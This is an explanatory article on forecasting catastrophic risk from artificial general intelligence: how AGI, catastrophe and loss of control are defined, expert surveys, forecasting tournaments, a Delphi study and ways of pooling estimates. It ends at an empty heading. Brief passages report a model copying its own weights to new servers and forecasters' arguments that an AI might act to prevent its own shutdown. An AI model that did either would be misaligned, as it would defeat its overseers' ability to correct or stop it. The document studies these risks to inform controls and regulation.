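# Forecasting catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence to inform the design of controls and regulation

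## What is being forecast, and what the forecasts are for

Forecasting catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) means estimating how likely very capable, general-purpose AI is to cause harm on a vast scale, and working out beforehand how that harm could happen. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. The people who do this work include AI researchers, risk analysts, forecasters with a record of assigning accurate probabilities to world events, and specialists in human factors and ergonomics, the study of how people and machines work together. Companies use the results to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, and governments use them to decide what to require of companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors,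 notes that risk assessments now determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

A forecast is no clearer than the event it concerns, and researchers use most of the key words here in more than one sense.

### Artificial general intelligence

There is no generally accepted definition of AGI. Casper and Mindermann use the term for AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, which they take to imply a high degree of autonomy and the ability to do most economically valuable remote work. They call AI that far exceeds humans at any cognitive work artificial superintelligence. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, use AGI for non-human agents at or above human level, which includes superintelligence. *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, a project page from the University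 of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, where several of them work, describes systems that can perform every intellectual task a human can and that also have thoughts, worries and feelings of their own.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to make AGI measurable. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They give AI systems the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people and report a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard because, it argues, human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It also argues that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. A test score makes the definition measurable, but it doesn't answer the objection to using humans as the standard.

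Disagreement about what counts as AGI can change the period a forecast covers. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither man specified a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, the same model scored 62.7% with the standard test set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If forecasters are asked how likely a catastrophe is within ten years of AGI, those who think AGI has arrived will count the ten years as already begun, while those with a stricter definition might expect them to begin decades from now.

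### How large a harm counts

"Catastrophe" means harm above some stated size, which varies enormously between sources. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI, uses a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which forecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity, used the death of a tenth of all people within a five-year period, or about 800 million deaths. Other studies cover only extinction.

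An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The second category includes a world in which billions of people are alive but none of them can influence what happens anymore.

For a fixed cause and period, the thresholds based on deaths nest inside one another:

P(extinction) ≤ P(a tenth of humanity dies) ≤ P(more than 50 people die)

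A forecaster can therefore give 60% for the last and 1% for the first without contradiction, and two figures for "AI catastrophe" may differ only because the forecasters were asked different questions. Permanent disempowerment is not part of this chain, since it could in principle happen without mass death. Comparisons between forecasts of existential catastrophe and forecasts of extinction have to allow for that possibility.

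### Risk, hazard and harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advisers from over 30 countries, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A hazard is an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. In one laboratory study described in the report, researchers presented code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. The copying was a hazard, though it hurt nobody. To estimate the risk, an analyst would also need the probability that the copy keeps running, that nobody finds it or shuts it down, and that it then does something that injures people.

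The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people gives an expected loss of eight million lives, the same as the certain death of eight million. Many people would not treat the two as equal, because humanity could recover from the loss of eight million people but not from extinction, so analysts have good reason to report probability and severity separately. The expected loss is also very sensitive to errors in small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate. If the true chance in this example is one in a hundred thousand, the expected loss falls to 80,000.

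Arguments for early action rely heavily on the severity of the possible harm. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make the problem a security priority. That judgement may well be right, but it is not evidence that the chance is 5%, and the paper concedes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist.

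### Loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the result. Bengio and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring that the system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum" of phenomena. Read literally, it would include a chatbot that gets round one of its own safeguards.

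*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews published definitions of loss of control and finds no consensus. Some require an AI more intelligent than humans, and others only a "sufficiently capable" one. Some require the loss to be irreversible, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not clearly do so. The paper instead sorts scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). It places twelve scenarios from the literature on those two axes, using economic impact as a proxy for both, and defines three bands. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but stay below the level that United States agencies treat as nationally significant. "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great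 cost. "Strict loss of control" covers maximally severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

The bands are rough, as the paper acknowledges, and they exclude human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so the top band is narrower than existential catastrophe. Still, the scheme exposes a problem for forecasters. Two people with identical beliefs could answer "Will there be a loss of control by 2030?" with 99% and 1% if one has deviations in mind and the other extinction.

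There is also some confusion about where loss of control belongs in the sequence from hazard to harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites work that treats it as a harm in its own right, alongside death and financial loss. Most risk estimates make more sense if loss of control is a stage on the way to harm, since an uncontrolled system with no access to anything important might do very little harm.

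### Routes to catastrophe

Four routes to catastrophe recur in the literature. The first is misaligned goals, where an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, either because they specified a poor substitute for what they wanted or because the system learned the wrong lesson from its training. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The second route is misuse, where someone deliberately uses an AI system, even one without misaligned goals, to do harm. The Center for AI Safety gives engineered pandemics as an example. The third is accidents, which can happen even when the system's goals are sound and its users mean well. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes under accidental loss of control cases where several AI systems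 interact too fast for any human to intervene. The fourth and slowest route is a gradual loss of human influence, where people rely on AI for so many decisions, and for so long, that they lose the skills or the collective ability to take back control.

The routes can combine, as when competition between companies leads one of them to release a misaligned system early, but they require different evidence. Bengio and colleagues name three factors needed for an AI system to cause severe loss of control through its own actions: it must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has or can gain the opportunity to do so. Experts who think this outcome implausible usually deny that AI systems will be capable enough, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. None of the three factors matters much for the gradual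 route, where the AI need not resist anyone.

### Two meanings of "forecast"

Surveys of AI researchers and tournaments among forecasters produce probabilities of outcomes, like a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain. Researchers also use "forecast" to mean identifying in advance how a system that does not yet exist would work and where it could fail. *Forecasting Emergent Risks in Advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2022) does this for an imagined AGI that manages road transport. Stix and colleagues similarly model how society could drift into a condition where one malfunction is enough to cause loss of control, and they expressly decline to estimate the likelihood of particular scenarios.

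Analysts can make forecasts more useful to engineers and regulators by estimating the probability of each path to disaster. Engineers need to know the paths to decide what to change, and a single probability of extinction by 2100 doesn't identify them. Regulators also need the probabilities to decide which of forty possible failures to deal with first. Because paths overlap, adding their probabilities counts some disasters twice. Analysts also can't be sure they have listed every path, so the combined probability is only a lower bound, even if every estimate is right.

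The two kinds of forecast are also checked differently. Once a question has an answer, anyone can score the probabilities that people gave for it, although nobody could score a forecast of extinction if extinction happened. A failure scenario may prevent the accident it describes, because designers who read it can remove the fault. The lack of an accident is then not evidence for or against the scenario. Bengio and colleagues list detailed threat modelling (working out how a system could cause harm) and the estimation of uncertainty among the gaps in the evidence on loss of control, so both kinds of forecast were in short supply as of February 2026.

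### The 2021 systematic review

Little formal work existed a few years earlier. For their review, McLean and colleagues searched three academic databases in August 2020 for journal articles on the risks of AI at or above human level, and ended up with 16. The search returned 136 records, of which 39 were duplicates. They screened the titles and abstracts of the other 97, read 17 papers in full and kept 11, then added five from the bibliographies of those 11.

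Eight of the 16 were philosophical discussions. Five used some form of modelling, such as fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could produce it), two assessed existing risk standards or legal frameworks, and one was a survey. The team sorted the risks into six categories:

- an AGI removing itself from the control of its owners or managers
- an AGI being given, or developing, unsafe goals
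- the development of unsafe AGI, for example in a race to be first
- an AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management of AGI by existing risk and legal processes
- existential risks to humanity as a whole

This is useful as a list of topics, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) later included it as one of its frameworks. It is less useful as a risk model. Unsafe goals are a cause, inadequate management is a missing safeguard and existential risk is an outcome, so a single disaster could fall under all three headings.

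The figure of 16 also understates how much people had written, because the team excluded books, preprints and conference papers, while acknowledging that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences. More tellingly, only three of the 16 papers said what the AGI in question was supposed to do. Most formal methods of risk assessment start from a description of a system's tasks and goals, and the team argued that nobody can accurately forecast the range of risks without one. Several of the team later responded by inventing systems in enough detail to analyse, including the road manager and, in *When tomorrow comes* by Salmon, Baber and colleagues, an uncrewed combat aircraft.

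### Three classes of control

The Sunshine Coast group makes its forecasts to help design controls, meaning measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. In *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Salmon, Hancock and Carden (2019) identified three sets of controls that they thought needed immediate development and testing. The first set applies to designers and developers and is meant to ensure that they create safe systems. One example would be a board that reviews the risks of proposed research, an idea from one of the papers in the 2021 review. The second set is built into the AI itself and includes "common sense", morals, operating procedures and decision rules. The third covers the wider system in which the AI operates, through regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure.

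In one of their examples, an AGI tasked with preventing HIV decides to kill everyone who carries the virus. A single class of controls might not be enough to prevent this. Developers could test for that reading of the goal before release, or build in a rule against killing. If both failed, outside limits on what the system could reach might still stop it. The boundaries between classes are not perfectly clean, though. Confinement, in which developers run an AI in a sealed computing environment, is neither part of the AI nor quite part of wider society.

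Researchers gave several reasons for forecasting these risks before AGI exists. Salmon, Hancock and Carden observed that many controls on human behaviour rely on consciousness, emotion and moral values. An AGI would need none of these to cause harm, so existing controls would not simply carry over. McLean and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that if an AGI can redesign and improve itself, its makers' original controls may soon stop working, and there may be only one chance to get them right. Regulation had also lagged behind much simpler AI. The group believed that the tools for forecasting the risks and designing controls were already available. Analysts could model the controls in an existing system and how an AGI would probably behave within them, find the gaps, design new controls and run the model again to see whether the risks had gone.

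The argument that there is only one chance is the weakest of these arguments, because it depends on fast self-improvement. If capabilities grow over years, developers and regulators can correct early mistakes. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early can entrench measures that do not work, although waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. The group's review had also shown how hard it is to assess a system nobody has described.

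These objections still leave a case for starting with the controls that depend least on how the future AI works inside. Stix and colleagues take roughly this approach. They focus on where people deploy a system, what resources it can reach and what it is allowed to do, because researchers understand so little about which capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control. A power grid operator can restrict an AI system's permissions today without knowing whether the system counts as AGI.

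## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Published expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe combine individual opinions. Researchers decide whom to ask, how to word the question, whether participants see each other's reasoning and how to combine the answers. In a survey, people usually answer once and alone. In a forecasting tournament, they give probabilities, argue about them in teams, revise them and compete for prizes. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after the organisers show them the spread of the group's answers and the reasons behind them. A standing panel answers new questions about once a month.

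### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question had no deadline, so one respondent could have had 2040 in mind and another 2400. It also combined extinction with disempowerment, though a respondent might think disempowerment far more likely than extinction.

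AI Impacts asked several versions of a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. If 51% of people answer 10% or more, the median is at least 10%, so changing the question can double the median that newspapers report.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question. It also reported the complaint that speculative scenarios distract society from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That complaint is about priorities and doesn't affect whether 5% is too high. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the survey. If researchers who find the question silly tend not to answer it, those who remain will probably give higher numbers.

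More recent surveys have asked about researchers' attitudes and policy preferences. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to a variety of issues, in what they believe is the largest such survey. They suspected that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and wanted to know whether researchers at large agree with them. Sandle (November 2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This preference cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because a researcher who puts the risk at 1% might want a pause while a colleague who puts it at 20% might oppose one as unworkable.

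The choice of respondents can greatly affect a survey's results. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares put a close variant of the 2023 question to an audience at Harvard University, before and after an hour-long event about a book by Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges to choose from instead of a blank space. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range afterwards. Even the median before the event was about ten times the AI researchers' median. People who attend an event about a book with that title are not typical, and the added assumption rules out most of what might prevent a disaster, but the study can't separate the effects of the two. The event mainly raised the estimates of newcomers. Nine of the 15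 people who had known little about the subject raised theirs, whereas none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs.

Selection can be just as strong among specialists. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A reader objected in a comment that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, recommended memos advocating those ideas, and then polled them. The answers may be sincere, but they don't represent the views of the field as a whole.

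### Combining the answers

The gap between 5% and 16.2% in the 2023 survey is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose, to take an invented example, that five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is

(0.1% + 1% + 5% + 10% + 65%) / 5 = 16.2%

The one person who answered 65% accounts for 13 of those 16.2 percentage points.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. An analyst turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root because there are five answers, and turns the result back into a probability:

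odds: 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.1111, 1.8571

pooled odds = (0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 1.8571)^(1/5) ≈ 0.041

pooled probability = 0.041 / 1.041 ≈ 3.9%

The same five opinions therefore give a pooled value of 3.9%, a median of 5% or a mean of 16.2%. The methods also respond differently when one person changes their estimate. If the highest estimate rises from 65% to 95%, the median stays at 5%, the mean rises to 22.2% and the pooled value rises to 6.1%. If the lowest estimate falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the median and the mean hardly change, but the pooled value falls to about 1%. This is a problem for forecasts of extinction, since few people can reliably tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million one. A single estimate of exactly zero would make the pooled value zero.

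None of the three numbers is the group's "real" opinion. The median is a sensible choice when a few wild answers are likely, but it doesn't reflect how worried the worried minority is. The mean suits someone who has to act and thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right. The spread should be published with whichever number is used, because the median can be 5% even when hardly anyone in the group believes 5%.

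### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022, closing it a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The rest were experts on various threats to humanity, and about 30 of them specialised in AI. Hadshar, writing with the organisers, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams, refined their forecasts and wrote out their reasons. Participants could win prizes for good rationales as well as for accuracy.

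Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best scored highest. The method assumes that people who predict other forecasters' answers well also predict events well. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores track accuracy over short periods, but it is unclear whether they do so over decades.

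| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe and extinction by 2100 were almost six times and about eight times the superforecasters' estimates, respectively. The two groups still differed this much after months of debate with money at stake.

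Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five best-scoring AI experts had a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts. This is weak evidence that more skilled forecasters were less worried, because the group is so small. Superforecasters also owed their better scores to predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small social circle and often discuss forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts.

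In their written rationales, sceptics doubted that AI could overcome the logistics of killing everyone, including millions of people in remote places who pose no threat to it. They expected people to defend themselves, to regulate AI successfully and to keep it away from critical systems. The more worried participants answered that there are many possible means, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. They thought it might act first to prevent its own shutdown, or use up resources that people need to live, and that people would hand over critical systems because AI would run them more efficiently.

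Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. After the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arose by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. The superforecasters who replied gave 1% and the experts gave 6%, a sixfold difference. Their earlier figures for extinction by AI were 0.225% and 2%. The later question did not require AI to be the cause, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

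The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of eight.

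Researchers have since checked the tournament's short-range forecasts against events, but nobody can yet check the figures for 2050 or 2100.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute now runs a standing panel, LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and, for comparison, the general public. Superforecasters also answer many of the questions. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results as medians.

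The panel used the tournament's definition of a global catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This time the researchers asked for separate forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and at 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid scenario.

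The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. The increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, although small changes in such low estimates would change that ratio a lot. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

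The panel also forecast catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 10% for an AI-related one. The researchers also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. On that view, an engineered pandemic might count as an AI catastrophe because its makers used a chatbot, so part of the disagreement is about which catastrophes to classify as AI-related.

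For a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. They most often expected it to arise from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems that are autonomous or use AI. They expected transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, whereas in the 2022 tournament the experts were more pessimistic. The tournament's superforecasters may have doubted the extreme scale of the harm more than AI's potential to do harm.

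The rest of the wave concerned governments and crime:

- **Restrictions on releases.** Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released them.
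- **Democracy.** China and Russia are the two authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies, and without any assumption about AI the experts expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. Under rapid progress they gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies in the group become authoritarian.
- **Cybercrime.** Losses reported to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid scenario.

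*Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, gives the average expert's probabilities as 23% for rapid progress by 2030 and 28% for slow progress. A reader objected that the institute had misreported the answers to this question, perhaps significantly. The overall risk depends on these probabilities. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and a forecaster accepted the panel's risk figures for 2100, which are 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. The forecaster would put the overall risk at 6% if they thought the two scenarios equally likely, and at 9.2% if they gave rapid progress a 90% chance. News of faster progress can therefore raise someone's overall estimate even if their view of each scenario stays the same.

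### A Delphi study of 24 risks

To rank AI risks, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

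For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw the distribution of answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and could revise their own answers. The published probability of catastrophic harm from each risk is the mean number of points the experts gave that level.

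In a "business as usual" scenario, where organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks, respondents' average estimate was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from AI systems that can, for example, deceive, develop weapons or spread copies of themselves, whether through misuse, bad goals or accident. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0%, and the concentration of power at 18.0%. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes only the uncertainty about the average opinion of people like these respondents, so the true risk may lie outside it.

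The experts then estimated the risks again, assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them. Their estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. The estimate for competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%, and the estimate for misaligned AI fell by eight points to 9%. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. All 24 risks remained at 5% or more.

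These figures cannot be added up to get the probability of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that probability, and they caution against reading their results that way. The 18 highest risks alone would add up to more than 180%. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in at least two of them, and one disaster could set off others.

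They also acknowledge that the panel's members were specialists in AI risk with no demonstrated record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues. Restricting members to their own areas may have increased this bias, because people often choose to work on what alarms them.

The answer format may have pushed the numbers up as well. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly across the five boxes, which would put 20 on "catastrophic". The results can't all be guesswork of this kind, since the risks received clearly different scores. But a scale with five boxes tends to produce larger answers at the extremes than a blank space where forecasters can write 0.01%.

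### Why the numbers look so far apart

For roughly the same period, to 2030, the Delphi panel put the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, at least twenty times the probability that LEAP's median expert gave for an AI catastrophe, which was between 0.08% and 1%. A reader who didn't know how each group defined "catastrophe" would think that one of them must be badly wrong.

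| Exercise | Harm | Deadline | Whose answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median of 1,321 AI researchers | 5% |
| 2022 tournament | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2030; 2100 | Median of 30 AI experts | 0.35%; 12% |
| 2022 tournament | The same | 2030; 2100 | Median of 88 superforecasters | 0.01%; 2.13% |
| LEAP, slow progress | The same | 2030; 2100 | Median expert | 0.08%; 2% |
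| LEAP, rapid progress | The same | 2030; 2100 | Median expert | 1%; 10% |
| LEAP, smaller event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median expert | 62% |
| Delphi, dangerous capabilities | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | Mean of experts on that risk | 21.5% |

The size of the harm is probably the main reason. LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths, more than 700 times the Delphi study's. The Delphi study also counts a disaster that kills no one as a catastrophe if it costs enough money. Estimates also varied widely with the size of the harm within LEAP's own panel. For 2050, the median expert gave 62% for the smaller event and between 1% and 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity.

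Estimates can depend heavily on the deadline, although it explains none of the difference between these two figures. The tournament's AI experts gave 0.35% for 2030 and 12% for 2100, and the 2023 survey set no deadline. Results also depend on who is asked, as the gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022 shows, and on the type of average, since one study used means and the other medians.

The two panels' estimates are much closer when compared on more similar terms. Multiplying LEAP's 62% by the 25% chance that the event comes by 2031 gives about 16% for an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. This figure is rough, because medians don't strictly multiply this way. The Delphi panel's 21.5% is still surprisingly high, given that it covers only one of 24 risks and has a much higher threshold for deaths. Intangible harms may explain some of the remaining difference,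 as may financial losses if some experts added them up over five years. At the 2025 rate, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would exceed $100 billion in that time, although only some of those losses involve AI. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

Details like this are quickly lost when results are reported second-hand. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the Delphi result as a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions", though the experts could equally have been thinking of a financial disaster.

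In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people or more by 2050. The median estimate was therefore below 5%.

### What conditional forecasts leave out

LEAP's figures for slow and rapid progress are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. The worlds in which progress turns out slow may be safer for other reasons, so the forecasts alone don't show that a policy which slowed AI down would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2100 from 10% to 2%.

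An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose the world's powers are equally likely to turn out cooperative or hostile. If they cooperate, progress is slow with a probability of 80% and the risk of catastrophe is 1%. If they are hostile, progress is slow with a probability of only 20% and the risk is 9%. Suppose also that the speed of progress has no effect on the risk at all. A forecaster who knew all this would correctly give:

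P(catastrophe | slow) = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 9% = 2.6%

P(catastrophe | rapid) = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 9% = 7.4%

The risk is almost three times as high when progress is rapid, but a law that slowed progress and left the hostility in place would leave the overall risk unchanged at 5%.

The real case is probably less extreme. LEAP's forecasters gave a plausible causal reason for the difference, that slow progress leaves more time to adapt, and the institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress. A policy could also slow AI in ways that LEAP's scenario does not cover. If one country slowed down while its rivals did not, global progress might still be rapid, with different companies in the lead.

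The Delphi study's second scenario is closer to a question about policy, since the experts had to imagine people taking action. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described that action only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have had different measures in mind, such as mandatory testing or a voluntary code. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which measures would work, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% can't be attributed to any particular one. To estimate a policy's effect, researchers would need to describe the policy, ask experts for the risk with and without it, and ask how it would change each step towards the harm.

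### Personal estimates

In September 2026 several people at leading AI companies made their own estimates of the risk public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned, according to Common Dreams, that many of his colleagues privately feared "superhuman systems" could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026), though he regarded present models as low risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible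 loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

These people know the technology at first hand, and some of them have seen systems that the public has not. That is a good reason to take them seriously, but it doesn't turn their figures into a survey. People who think the risk negligible seldom announce it, and newspapers seldom report it when they do. (Language models give similar answers: according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), that was their estimate when researchers put the 2023 survey's question to them.)

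A personal estimate also mixes beliefs about the technology with beliefs about what people will do. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of Soares's book, distinguishes between people who think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe and those who think it can but won't. Two people might both estimate the risk at 10%, but if governments agreed on strict limits, one would lower the estimate to 1% and the other only to 9%. Only the first person's view gives governments much reason to pursue those limits.

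## Probabilities built from arguments and from historical comparisons

A single probability of catastrophe, such as 10%, doesn't show whether the forecaster doubts the danger or trusts people to deal with it. Forecasters can separate those beliefs by splitting the route to catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the results, much as engineers do with event trees. They can also set the details aside and ask how often comparable events have ended in disaster. One forecaster can use either method without a crowd, but both require considerable judgement.

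### Carlsmith's six premises

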